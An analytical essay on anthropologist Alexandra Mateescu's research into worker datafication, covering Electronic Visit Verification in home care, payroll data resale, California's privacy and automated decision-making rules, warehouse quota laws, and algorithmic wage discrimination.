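# Alexandra Mateescu on worker datafication and how workers contest it

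## Mateescu's account of how employers turn workers into data

Worker datafication means turning workers' activities, pay and personal characteristics into data that employers and others can analyse, act on or sell. Examples include a time clock that stores fingerprints and a payroll file that a lender reads before approving a loan. Alexandra Mateescu, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, has studied such practices for about ten years. Her *Challenging Worker Datafication* (2023), an introduction for workers and policymakers, surveys how American employers gather and use data about their staff, and how lawmakers, unions and workers push back.

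Mateescu studied at the University of Chicago and then worked as a cashier, nanny, call centre worker and tutor, as she told the Siegel Family Endowment in *Alexandra Mateescu on Workers’ Experience of Technology, Worker Power, and Finding Hope* (2026). She joined Data & Society when gig platforms such as Uber were still fairly new, and helped to found its Labor Futures programme. Her research uses interviews and workshops, mostly in low-wage trades. Her staff profile, Data & Society's *Alexandra Mateescu*, lists research on care workers who find jobs through apps, the human labour behind automation in shops and on farms, and the digital systems of state welfare. These projects share the observation that employers tend to try out surveillance tools on jobs that society undervalues, and that the tools then spread to other jobs.

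The 2023 explainer synthesizes legal scholarship, statutes, union documents and journalism, nearly all of it about the United States. It contains no new data, so each example is only as reliable as the reporting behind it. Mateescu treats data as a way to gain and organize knowledge about a workplace. Employers usually choose what to record, so the record reflects their priorities. She does not conclude that workers should oppose all data collection, since some data can make a workplace safer and employers can also do harm by declining to collect it. For example, a company that keeps poor injury records can claim not to know about the injuries.

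### From collection to resale

Mateescu's examples of datafication fall into a sequence, though she does not number the stages. Employers first collect data through wearables, phone apps, keystroke loggers, facial recognition and a paper form on which employees report about themselves. Employers and their vendors then pool the records. A personnel file may be combined with a location log, or with health data from a workplace wellness platform, which the main US health privacy law does not cover. From these records they infer things that nobody wrote down, such as how productive a person is or what she will do next. Managers then act on the inferences. Using software and worker data to assign, pace, evaluate, pay or discipline people is usually called algorithmic management. Finally, the data may leave the workplace when someone sells them or trains an AI system on them.

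Employers can use an inference even if it is wrong. Mateescu cites German journalists who tested a product that rates job candidates' personalities from video interviews and found that the scores changed when the candidate put on glasses or a headscarf. Better data might not help, because it is doubtful that a face reveals fitness for a job.

Mateescu uses Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon owns, as an example of inference about whole groups. In 2020, Business Insider saw internal documents about a map of stores "at risk" of unionizing. Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* reports that each of 510 stores had a risk score computed from more than two dozen metrics, including staff turnover, employee "loyalty" and calls to a human resources tip line. Other inputs were average pay, total sales and an index of racial and ethnic diversity,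 according to the passage of Business Insider's article that Moguldom quotes. Most of these are figures that any large grocer might hold, and few have anything directly to do with a union, but the company combined them to predict where one might form.

Mateescu reverses one detail of Whole Foods' map of stores likely to unionize. She writes that the diversity index marked stores with high diversity as targets, but according to the passage in Moguldom, the stores at higher risk had lower diversity and lower pay. Inverse's *Whole Foods Is Tracking Which Stores Are Most Likely to Unionize* also links lower diversity to higher risk. Her larger point still holds, though the correction changes which workers the map singled out. Whole Foods said that the map let it direct resources to the stores it identified, but didn't specify the resources, so the reporting is stronger evidence of the prediction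 than of what managers did with it.

The score also describes a store as a whole, so a cashier who deleted her own file would barely change the average. Mateescu therefore discusses the map as an example of collective data harm, which is harm that data practices do to workers as a group and that one person's privacy choices cannot prevent.

Payroll data is the clearest example of resale. Most American workers are paid every two weeks or less often, and apps such as DailyPay and Payactiv advance them wages they have already earned. OnLabor's *Can Fintech Put Payroll Data to Work for Workers* describes how financial firms read payroll records and pass them to lenders, who can then serve people whom ordinary credit checks miss. Workers get money faster and more cheaply, but critics say that they give up privacy and that the apps help employers avoid raising wages.

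Mateescu sides with the critics, writing that many employers now offer pay-advance apps and that these apps sell workers' data to financial and credit institutions. She also describes Argyle, a company that connects payroll accounts to other businesses, as a data broker that collects data on people's income, typical hours and reputation and sells it to firms such as payday lenders. In an article on Argyle, Krebs on Security (2021) reproduced an advertisement that offered workers up to $500 for their payroll account's username and password, plus $25 for every month the login kept working.

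Argyle rejects the label of data broker. In a comment to the US consumer finance regulator, Argyle (2023) objected to any rule that groups companies handling data with the consumer's permission with companies that have no relationship with the consumer. In *Payroll Connectivity Innovator Calls on FTC to Examine Practices*, Argyle alleged that the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian collect payroll records on millions of Americans without their consent and sell the records to lenders, landlords and debt collectors.

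Argyle has a commercial interest in that accusation, but the distinction is real. A driver who connects her account to get a cheaper loan has chosen to share her data, while the people in the credit bureaus' files, according to Argyle, never had a choice. Sharing can also help people who struggle to borrow in the usual way. Elinfonet's *Workers Are Trading Staggering Amounts of Data for Payday Loans* mentions immigrants without credit scores and gig workers with uneven earnings. Still, someone who is short of money the week before payday has limited freedom to refuse. And Mateescu is mostly concerned with what happens later, when wage records are used to help decide who gets credit or housing.

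### Electronic Visit Verification

Mateescu's fieldwork includes a case that shows each of the early stages, from collection to a decision about pay. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, pays for home care, which helps older and disabled people who would otherwise need an institution to bathe, dress and eat. In 2016 Congress required every state to introduce Electronic Visit Verification, or EVV, for this work. This is usually a smartphone app. KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* (2026) lists six things the system must record: who receives the care, who gives it, what kind it is, where it happens, the date, and the start and end times. Medicaid's guidance, *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*, set deadlines of January 2020 for personal care and January 2023 for home health services, and a state that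 missed them could lose up to 1% of its federal matching rate.

For her 2021 report *Electronic Visit Verification*, Mateescu interviewed advocates, activists, and twenty workers and recipients of care around the country. She found that officials had built the verification system on a poor understanding of how home care works, and that it created unacknowledged tasks for both workers and clients. The statute called for a minimal burden, but she argues that state policies and software design went well beyond what it required. GPS tracking is one example, since the law requires a location for each visit but lets states establish it in other ways.

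The most immediate change was to timekeeping. Most workers used to record their hours afterwards on a timesheet or web portal, which both worker and client signed. Shestack, in *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients*, explains that EVV requires an entry in real time. If the worker forgets to clock in, or the connection drops, she is responsible for getting the record corrected, and the unrecorded time goes unpaid until then. Virginia Eubanks, who reported on the Arkansas system with Mateescu for the Guardian, described one such case to McCarty Carino (2021), in *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects*. A disabled man, LeDanté Walker, bought his care worker a second phone so that she could use the app. Her first paycheck, for two weeks' work, was $900 short, and he emptied his emergency savings to support her.

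Some states also draw a geofence, a virtual boundary around the client's home, and flag any worker who clocks in or out beyond it. Eubanks told McCarty Carino about a worker who took her client to a doctor's appointment that ran late, stopped with him for a meal and clocked out there. The next morning her agency called to ask why she was clocking out at Pizza Hut. Rafaela, who appears in Mateescu's report and whom Shestack also discusses, is her mother's registered carer and has two small children. The app flags the visit when she brings her mother to her own house. It therefore tracks the client as well as the worker. In a 2020 survey by the National Council on Independent Living, a disability organization, a third of respondents said that they stayed home more often because of EVV.

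Arkansas and its contractor replied that the early problems were over and that the geofence alerts were informational and did not indicate errors. Eubanks said that in late July 2021 she was still hearing from carers who had been waiting for pay since March.

Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021), who had no part in Mateescu's project, found much the same. For *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, they interviewed twelve clients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas, and heard about late pay, intrusive tracking and care time lost to logging in. But some interviewees thought that EVV made workers arrive on time, which mattered most for older clients with cognitive limitations, and when it worked it kept more accurate records than paper. The two studies are good evidence of what goes wrong and how, but with about twenty users in each, they can't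 show how often.

The argument for EVV rests on fraud, which is a reasonable concern because home care happens out of sight and some clients have dementia. State Medicaid fraud units won 298 convictions involving personal care attendants in fiscal year 2024, according to KFF. The average was well over 400 a year from 2015 to 2022, before EVV was fully in place. The drop could mean that EVV deterred fraud or that investigators turned to other cases, and the totals aren't enough to tell which. The expected savings look modest in any event. Miller and colleagues cite a Congressional Budget Office forecast that EVV would save $290 million over ten years, or about $6 a year for each of the 4.8 million people in the programmes it covers.

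In the later article *Working against the Clock*, Mateescu (2024) adds that EVV helps the state draw a finer line between paid and unpaid care. This matters most to people like Rafaela, whose working hours and family life overlap. The app's timestamps and map coordinates now determine what counts as paid care, which mother and daughter used to settle between themselves.

### Why American employers may collect so much

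Congress mandated EVV, but American employers can adopt most other monitoring without a mandate because the law does little to stop them. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on worker data, and Mateescu describes the state laws as piecemeal. Illinois restricts the collection of biometric data, and workers there have won lawsuits, including one against a logistics company that took fingerprints at its time clocks without notice or consent. Since 2022, New Jersey has required employers to give written notice when they put a GPS tracker in an employee's vehicle. California goes furthest of the states she discusses, with a general privacy law that also protects employees of large businesses.

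When she wrote, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission had asked the public for evidence on worker surveillance, and the National Labor Relations Board had issued a memo warning that intrusive monitoring can interfere with organizing. In 2026, she told the Siegel Family Endowment about staffing purges and sweeping repeals at the agencies that enforce workplace standards.

Much privacy law relies on notice and consent, which lets a company collect data if it tells the person and the person agrees. Mateescu thinks this fits workers badly. Borrowing a phrase from Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she calls them "captive populations", more so than consumers, because the employment contract stands in for consent. A shopper can delete an app whose terms she dislikes and lose only a discount, but a warehouse worker would lose her wages if she refused the terms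 of her scanner. The worker may not even know those terms, which can be scattered over a contract, a handbook and several formal notices, and she gets no paid time to read them.

"Captive" is a strong word, because workers do quit. Many of the clients Miller and colleagues interviewed believed that EVV's pay errors discouraged carers from joining or staying in the work. But quitting did not change the system for the carers who stayed, and it left clients with fewer people to look after them.

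Mateescu also disputes the claim that workers don't mind being monitored. She quotes a 2019 Fast Company article by Rick Wartzman, who wrote that abuse of workers' privacy did not seem to be "much of a real issue" in most American workplaces, and replies that this ignores the many campaigns in which workers have connected monitoring with harder work and lower pay. Her reply is only partly successful, because campaigns prove that some workers object, and she offers no survey of what the majority think. She argues more convincingly in later remarks to the Siegel Family Endowment that workplaces are so opaque about data that many workers cannot even begin to question how the technology operates. People who don't know what their employer records will report little concern about it, so their silence is weak evidence of consent. The carers in Arkansas, for example, noticed EVV when their pay was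 wrong.

### Old timekeeping software and new training data

In the same interview, Mateescu says that a tool's sophistication is a poor guide to how much it affects a working day. Timekeeping software comes up often when she talks to workers about surveillance. It is old and dull, but she says it is behind much of the wage theft, or withholding of earned pay, in many industries. This fits what happened with EVV, where the most damaging failure for many carers was a clock that did not register them.

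Her most recent work does turn to advanced systems. The explainer had already mentioned that worker data had become a commodity for building AI, and Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto develop the point in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (2026). They write that companies increasingly train AI on workers' voices, faces and knowledge, including tacit knowledge that nobody has put in a manual. Actors and fashion models faced this problem early because they sell their likeness. The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa coined the term "captured capital" for worker data that is valuable to an employer for more than managing the workforce. The concept raises the question of who owns that value. The main legal disputes are over copyright, but most workers have never controlled the intellectual property in what they make, so stronger copyright law would help them little.

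Two of the primer's examples show how broad the idea is. Amazon generates synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real human activity, to simulate its warehouses, and uses the simulations to design the benchmarks it measures workers against. Workers could therefore be held to a pace that no colleague has ever worked at. Several start-ups have built copies of sites such as Gmail and Airbnb in which AI agents practise office tasks. I think calling these copies worker data stretches the term, because they reproduce the setting of a job and need not contain a record of any worker.

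The evidence for the wider claim comes from 15 interviews that Mateescu and colleagues held in mid-2025 with 21 experts from labour groups, civil society, policy and research. Such experts are well placed to notice a new practice early but less able to measure how many employers have adopted it.

### Limiting the data or taking control of it

Mateescu divides responses to worker datafication into two kinds. Some people try to limit the flow of data by seeking rights for individual workers to see, correct or delete what an employer holds, outright bans on collection, or rules against particular uses, such as warehouse quotas that leave no time for a toilet break. Others try to take control of data. Workers pool their own records to check an employer's account, and unions bargain over what data employers may gather and how they may use it.

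Protecting workers' privacy can conflict with organizing, because workers have to share personal information to compare their pay or sign up colleagues. Amazon used this conflict during a union drive. In posters in its warehouses, it warned workers that the Amazon Labor Union was collecting their personal information and urged them to protect their signatures and privacy.

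## California's privacy law as a protection for workers

The California Consumer Privacy Act is the main American example of worker data rights, the legal rights a worker has over data about her. The state legislature passed it in 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020. It treats every resident as a "consumer", even in dealings with an employer, and since January 2023 workers at large firms have had much the same rights as customers. A worker can ask what personal information the company holds about her, where it came from and who else received it. She can have mistakes corrected, ask the company to delete what it collected from her, and stop it from selling her data. She can also restrict some uses of sensitive information, such as her precise location, union membership and private messages.

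Littler, a law firm that represents employers, explains that the act applies to businesses with revenue above $26.6 million or with large volumes of personal data. Small employers and non-profits are exempt, so a small home care agency that tracks its carers by phone would usually not have to give them these rights.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) writes the detailed rules. Its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a company's collection and use of data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a purpose that the person would expect, or to a compatible one that the company has disclosed. This rule could matter more to workers than the right to deletion, because it binds an employer even when nobody files a request. But an employer can go beyond those purposes if the worker consents.

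In September 2025 the state approved new rules on automated decision-making technology, software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply. In *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), the CPPA presented them as part of the strongest privacy protections in the country.

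### When software sets a worker's pay

A large California retailer might use software to calculate a delivery driver's rate per delivery each week from her speed, her location data and the shifts she has accepted before. California's privacy rules apply to "significant decisions", which include those about pay, hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension, termination and the allocation of work to employees.

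The retailer must first work out whether the rules cover its software, which they do only if the software makes the decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A supervisor who clicks "approve" on two hundred rates without reading them would not meet this standard. If the supervisor did review each rate this way, the rules would not cover the system and the driver would get none of the rights they grant.

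Business groups had lobbied for a narrow definition. The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) gave, as an example of automated decision-making, a company that uses a spreadsheet to find what its best managers have in common and then promotes junior staff who share those traits. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) objected that the draft went too far and that opt-outs should cover only decisions made without human involvement. The final regulations adopt that limit in their definition and omit the spreadsheet example.

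Ellie Spangler, who analysed the rules for the Roosevelt Institute in 2026, expects employers to exploit the definition because they classify their own systems. The rules exclude spreadsheets and calculators, and she also worries that a company could call its pay formula a spreadsheet. But that exclusion applies only when the tool does not replace human decision-making, so the label alone would not exempt the formula.

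The CPPA can audit companies and open an investigation on its own initiative or after a sworn complaint, so Spangler overstates the problem when she writes that no authority can check an employer's claims. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) reported that the agency had hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions in progress. Still, a driver who never received a notice has little reason to suspect there is anything to complain about.

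If the retailer accepts that the rules apply, it must give her a notice before it uses her data in this way. She learns from it that software sets her rate, what kinds of information affect the rate, and how the company uses the result. The retailer may leave out trade secrets, and it makes the first judgment about what counts as one. It may also leave out details that would weaken its security or help people commit fraud. So she might read that "delivery history and location" affect her pay without finding out that accepting low-paid jobs lowers her future offers. Spangler expects most workers to receive the notice when they start the job, which is a bad time to question its terms.

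Once the software has set her pay, the driver can ask for an explanation. The retailer must describe the logic that turned her information into a rate, though it can again leave out trade secrets. But if a company has used a system on someone more than four times in a year, it may instead summarize that person's results over the past twelve months and the factors that affected them on average. Software that sets pay weekly passes that threshold in its second month, so a driver who asks why her rate fell in a particular week may get only the general pattern for the year. She also has no right to learn what her colleagues earned for the same deliveries, although the retailer may volunteer figures for the workforce.

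A worker's strongest protection would be the right to opt out. She can normally tell her employer to stop using software for a significant decision about her, and the employer then has 15 business days to comply. However, the employer can refuse if it uses the software solely for setting pay or allocating work, and the software "works for the business's purpose" and does not unlawfully discriminate on grounds such as race or sex.

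Software that pays each driver the least she will accept could meet all of these conditions. It works for the business's purpose if that purpose is to cut labour costs, and it need not break discrimination law if pay differences don't follow a protected characteristic. The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for the use of collected data to set opaque pay that varies from worker to worker for similar work. California's exception does not require pay to be fair, predictable or equal for equal work.

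The word "solely" may narrow the exception. Elsewhere, the rules give the example of an employer whose productivity software allocates work, sets pay and selects people for demotion. On a plain reading, that employer could not use the exception, though it could avoid this by handling pay in a separate system.

The driver may have no right of appeal either. The rules let an employer offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out, but an employer that relies on the pay exception doesn't have to offer an appeal. If the retailer offered one anyway, the reviewer would have to consider the driver's evidence and have the power to change her rate. But the reviewer would probably be another of the retailer's employees, and the driver would have to argue her case without the formula or her colleagues' figures. She would have more protection if the software had fired her, because the pay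 exception does not cover termination and the retailer would owe her either an opt-out or an appeal.

She still has the older right to correct inaccurate data. If the system logged her van at the depot while she was out delivering, correcting the record could raise her pay. Correction won't help her if the data are accurate and the formula pays poorly.

The retailer must also write a risk assessment. Here the rules do mention the problem, since their examples of possible harms include paying people less "based upon profiling". The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit uses of data whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits. But the retailer weighs the risks and benefits itself, and it doesn't have to consult the drivers or show them the report. The CPPA sees the full report only if it asks, and the assessment for software in use before 2026 isn't due until the end of 2027.

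### Treating workers as consumers

Mateescu published her explainer about two years before California approved these rules, but the driver's case supports much of her argument. She argues that individual rights leave each worker to find out what data is collected, correct it and opt out, and that workers may be able to do little more than adjust their privacy preferences. The driver would have to read the notice, file a request, interpret the answer and decide whether the matter was worth a dispute with her employer.

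The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Worker Privacy* gives an example of the captive consent that Mateescu describes. Amazon put AI cameras in its delivery vehicles and reportedly made drivers sign a biometric consent form or risk losing their jobs. California's rules forbid employers to retaliate against people who exercise their privacy rights, which should help a driver who asks for an explanation. But the ban on retaliation doesn't give the driver a right to refuse a system that falls under an exception.

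Mateescu also objects that disclosure doesn't change the decision itself. She quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group, which argued that telling workers an algorithm has lowered their wages is no substitute for rules that make wages fair. In *New Technologies Require Thinking More Expansively About Protecting Workers*, Mateescu (2024) concluded that data rights give workers some control but "do little to challenge the broader systems that drive decision-making". Under the California rules, this is about right for pay but a little harsh for dismissals, which a worker can at least appeal to someone with the power to reverse them.

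Dubal (2025), in *Data Laws at Work*, makes a more fundamental criticism, focusing on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law and the model for California's. In her view, such laws make a "category error" by treating workers as autonomous people who can study the terms and then accept or refuse them. Consumers are roughly in that position, but workers are not because the law itself subordinates them to their employer while they are at work. She argues that workers' main interests are secure jobs, secure wages and dignity, which a right to information does not provide.

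Dubal also questions what workers could do with the information, because algorithmic management can harm them in ways that no labour law forbids. Supporters of transparency tend to assume that it will expose violations of existing labour law, which workers can then challenge. But a system may, for instance, judge a driver by constantly comparing her with other drivers, so that her pay falls although she works as hard as before and breaks no rule. She could learn this from a complete explanation and still have no legal right to enforce.

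Dubal's evidence comes from ride-hail drivers in Europe who sued Uber and Ola under the GDPR. With support from the App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, they won access to information about pay and terminations after years in court. But she finds that the drivers have been unable to use these landmark judgments to reduce harm systematically. She concludes that the law should restrict harmful practices directly, as older workplace laws do, and she has proposed a ban on algorithmic wage discrimination.

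The Uber and Ola cases are good evidence that disclosure is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence that it is useless. Platforms often treat their drivers as self-employed, which can deny them employees' bargaining rights, and a recognized union might do more with the same documents. The law article *Data Rights for Workers* agrees that consumer-style privacy law would protect workers little even if legislators extended it to them, but it proposes collective data rights and a say for workers in how employers use technology.

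### Prediction without personal files

All of these rights depend on an employer handling personal information. In *The "Privacy" Trap*, a policy brief from Data & Society and two labour organizations, Longiaru, Negrón and colleagues (2025) warn that companies can increasingly avoid this. They argue that techniques sold as "privacy-preserving" let a company analyse and predict workers' behaviour without handling their personal data, and so control them while complying with privacy law.

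Federated learning is one technique of this kind. The AEPD's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, from Spain's data protection authority, describes it as a way for many devices or organizations to train a shared model while the raw data stay where they are. Suppose that a company wants to predict which drivers will accept a badly paid shift:

1. It sends a copy of the same model to every driver's phone.
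2. Each phone trains its copy on that driver's history of accepted and refused offers.
3. The phone sends back the changes to the model's internal numbers and keeps the history.
4. A central server combines the changes from all the phones into an improved model and sends it out again.

After many rounds, the company has a model of how drivers respond to pay, though it never collected their histories in one place. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), which the British government body CDEI published in a joint series with the US standards agency, explains that attackers can still extract information about the training data. Fixing these leaks would not resolve Longiaru and colleagues' objection, because the company could still use an accurate prediction to lower drivers' pay. California's rules name federated learning as a safeguard that a company may list in its risk assessment.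 It protects drivers' records from exposure but does not prevent lower pay based on profiling, which the same rules list as a harm.

Even so, privacy law still constrains an employer that uses this technique more than the brief implies. If the model uses a driver's own history to set her rate, the company is probably still using personal information to make a decision about her, and the rules on notice and access should apply even if the calculation happens on her phone. The law protects drivers less when the company makes decisions about groups. It might cut the rate for every Sunday shift at one depot because the model predicts that enough drivers will come anyway. That decision doesn't depend on any one driver's record, so a driver has nothing useful to inspect or delete. The same was true of Whole Foods' union-risk scores, which rated whole stores.

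Synthetic data raise a similar problem. Seema Patel, a co-author of the brief, says in UC Law San Francisco's *Do 'Privacy-Preserving' Technologies Harm Workers?* (2025) that artificial records can be used to simulate and predict what workers will do. As Ganev and De Cristofaro point out in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), making such records typically involves processing sensitive personal information. Privacy law may therefore still apply at that stage, but it does less to restrict an employer that buys the finished simulation.

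It is unclear how common privacy-enhancing technologies are at work. Patel cites a forecast that their global market will grow from $2.4 billion in 2023 to $25.8 billion in 2033, but that forecast isn't specific to employers. However common they are, she wants lawmakers to regulate outcomes for workers and strengthen workers' bargaining power, because rules written for the newest technique will soon be out of date.

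### Pooled requests and lawsuits

Mateescu sees value in worker data rights because they can require employers to disclose their practices and sometimes to justify them. She adds that European trade unions have used the GDPR to challenge both how employers treat individual workers and how they collect data in general.

Spangler wants American unions to do something similar with California's access right, though she calls the rules completely inadequate for regulating algorithmic management. She proposes that ten thousand workers request explanations together and that their union combine the answers. A single answer covers only one driver's pay, but by comparing thousands, the union could learn whether drivers who do similar work get different rates, and which factors go with the difference. It could then use that evidence in contract talks or take it to the legislature.

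The plan is more promising than Spangler's reading of the rules suggests. The regulation refers to the results for the individual who asked, whereas Spangler believes that the yearly summary describes how the system treated similar workers on average, which would hide most of the differences a union wants to find. With individual results, ten thousand summaries would give a union ten thousand separate data points, and it could compare colleagues, which no single driver can demand. Employers could still withhold trade secrets or claim that a human makes the decisions. The plan also needs an organization that can persuade thousands of people to file requests and then analyse the replies, and most low-wage workers have no union.

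California's law is also hard for workers to enforce themselves. It lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches, so a driver whose employer ignores the rules on notice has to rely on the state to act. In Illinois, by contrast, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue a company that takes their fingerprints or face scans without written notice and consent. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

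The fingerprint-clock ruling that Mateescu cites, Tims v. Black Horse Carriers (2023), helped workers but was narrower than her description suggests. The Illinois Supreme Court held that people have five years to sue under any part of the act, whereas a lower court had allowed only one year for some claims. The justices did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

Two weeks later, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the same court ruled that every scan without consent was a separate violation. An employee who scanned a finger several times a day could have thousands of claims, and White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the state amended the act so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. Workers can still sue, but the change greatly reduces the damages employers might owe.

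The Illinois act is also a notice-and-consent law, and employers can satisfy its consent requirement with a release that workers sign "as a condition of employment". An employer that collects the signatures can keep using its fingerprint clock, and a worker who won't sign can lose her job.

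## Laws on warehouse quotas and algorithmic pay

Some laws limit what employers may do with data, whether or not workers agreed to its collection. Mateescu presents these laws as a response to collective data harm, because a limit on quotas covers everyone in a warehouse. Her main example is Amazon, where pressure to work fast has coincided with injury rates far above the industry average.

### How scans become a quota

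Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, describe the tracking from the workers' side, drawing on online forums for Amazon warehouse staff and interviews with 16 workers from 16 warehouses in twelve states. A worker starts by scanning her badge at a workstation, which links her activity there to her name. Each time she scans the barcode on an item, shelf or container, the system records what she handled and how many seconds have passed since her last scan. It uses these records to calculate her "rate", the number of tasks she completes in an hour, which her managers can watch in real time.

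Forum members put the standard for new pickers, who fetch goods from storage, at over 200 items an hour, and the peak-season rate at 420. That is about one item every 18 seconds, or every 9 at the peak. Workers who fall short can face discipline or lose their jobs.

The scans miss much of the work. Restocking a packing station or training a colleague produces few or no scans, so the worker appears idle unless someone enters a code by hand. Interviewees also said a stopped conveyor could count against them. They were mostly in their twenties and came from the forums, so their opinions may not be typical, but they described the same basic system at different sites.

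### What the quota laws forbid

California's Warehouse Quotas law took effect in January 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work that an employee may be punished for missing. Employers must describe each quota in writing, along with the penalties for missing it.

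California forbids warehouse quotas that keep people from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety standards. Toilet time includes the walk there, which can be long in a large warehouse. Mateescu writes that California and New York "set quota limits", but neither state caps the number of items per hour. A quota can break California's law indirectly by leaving no time for breaks. For example, if a picker can safely handle 200 items an hour and her quota is 1,600 for eight hours of work, one ten-minute break leaves her 33 items short. Her employer cannot legally punish her for missing a quota like that, or one it never disclosed.

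A worker who thinks a quota has kept her from taking breaks can also request her speed data for the last 90 days. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of her first request that year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support for the bill from unions and workers' groups, while business groups called it unnecessary and predicted more lawsuits.

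New York followed in June 2023. *Protection from quotas* (New York State Senate, 2023) protects breaks and toilet use but, unlike California's rule, does not mention safety standards. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, wrote that legislators had "watered down" the act before it took effect. But according to Insurance Journal (2023), a New York worker can request the combined speed data of similar employees at her site as well as her own, so she can check whether her quota is out of line with what her colleagues manage. California's privacy rules don't give workers this comparison. Since June 2025, large New York warehouses have also had to meet requirements aimed at muscle and joint injuries from the strain of the work, as Mondaq explains.

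### Enforcement against Amazon

In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for 59,017 violations at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. At $100 each, the penalties came to $5.9 million for a period of about five months. The violations were failures to give written notice of quotas, so the state did not have to prove that the pace was too fast. Fortune (2024) nonetheless reported that the state had fined Amazon for working people so hard that it endangered them.

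Amazon argued that it didn't need a quota system because it used "peer-to-peer evaluation", as 404 Media reported. If an employer judges a picker against her colleagues, her target rises whenever they speed up, and she can't know at the start of a shift how much work will be enough. The employer could claim that it has no number to disclose. The commissioner rejected Amazon's argument because the law covers any required speed that a worker can be punished for missing. Amazon appealed, according to Athrappully (2024). The dispute matters beyond these two warehouses because other employers could copy the relative standard if it escaped the law.

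The law may also have achieved more than the fine reflects. The commissioner's office had contacted more than 1,000 employers and given those out of compliance a chance to correct their practices, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. The commissioner said that Amazon "declined to engage".

### Injury figures and safety monitoring

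Amazon announced in 2021 that it would halve its injury rate by 2025. In 2024 the rate was still more than 80% above that goal, according to *Failure to Deliver* (2025), in which the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, analyzed the data Amazon reports to the federal workplace safety agency. The coalition also calculated that Amazon employed 39% of American warehouse workers that year but had 56% of the industry's serious injuries. Those shares imply that Amazon warehouse workers were about twice as likely to be seriously injured as those at other companies.

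Amazon emphasizes the trend, saying that its rate of recordable injuries in American general warehousing fell by 16% in 2025 and by 39% over six years. Both accounts can be right, because a company can improve quickly and still be more dangerous than its competitors. We can't tell from either set of figures whether quota laws helped, because the figures are national, the laws cover particular states, and Amazon changed its equipment and training over the same years.

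Amazon's most impressive figure is a 79% fall over six years in injuries that made a worker miss work. But this measure leaves out injured workers who move to lighter duties without missing a day. The Nation (2024) cites a calculation by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, that Amazon had 5.1 such "light duty" injuries per 100 employees, against 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Amazon replied that the categories are subjective and that competitors report under different codes. Moving injured workers to light duty can't explain the fall in Amazon's recordable injuries, though, because that measure counts both kinds.

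The recordable rate includes only injuries that need more than basic first aid, so it depends on how the person treating an injury classifies it. Mateescu cites evidence that Amazon workers could go only to on-site clinics, where managers often pressed medical staff to underreport or misclassify injuries. A Senate committee also accused Amazon of manipulating its injury data (Axios, *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges*, 2024). Amazon said the report was factually wrong and relied on selective, outdated information. If Amazon did undercount injuries, its true rate is higher than the published one, but the downward trend could still be real unless the undercounting grew over time.

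Employers argue that more monitoring can prevent injuries, which is reasonable because managers can't fix hazards that nobody has noticed. The cameras in Amazon's delivery vans detect unsafe driving, and drivers receive advice when they stop to make deliveries. Other companies sell wristbands that measure fatigue or heart rate and could warn workers before they get hurt.

Mateescu replies that such devices can shift responsibility from the employer to the worker. If a wristband alerts a packer that she is tired, she has to decide whether to slow down, and she may be penalized for missing her quota if she does. The same data can also end up in a disciplinary file. In Amazon's vans, if a driver keeps triggering warnings, the system notifies the contractor that employs her.

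Much of Amazon's case for its safety record rests on changing the job for everyone rather than watching individuals. Strains and sprains make up more than half of its recordable injuries, and Amazon points to robots that lift and carry heavy loads and tables that adjust to a worker's height as ways to prevent them. The AI Now Institute goes too far when it says workplace surveillance has little to do with safety, but a law could let employers collect safety data while forbidding them to use it for discipline.

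### Paying each driver differently

Dubal applies the same concern to pay with the idea of algorithmic wage discrimination. Many employees expect good work to bring higher wages over time. As Mateescu summarizes Dubal's argument, platforms such as Uber break this link and instead use the data they gather to steer each driver's behaviour and find out how little pay she will accept.

In a hypothetical example, a passenger pays £20 for a trip, and under a fixed 25% commission any driver would get £15. But the platform infers from its records that Amira accepts offers of £11 or more, while Ben refuses anything below £14, so it offers Amira £11 and Ben £14 for the same trip. Amira earns £3 less than Ben would because she has been less choosy in the past, perhaps because she needs the money more. Her acceptance confirms the platform's estimate, and she never sees Ben's offer.

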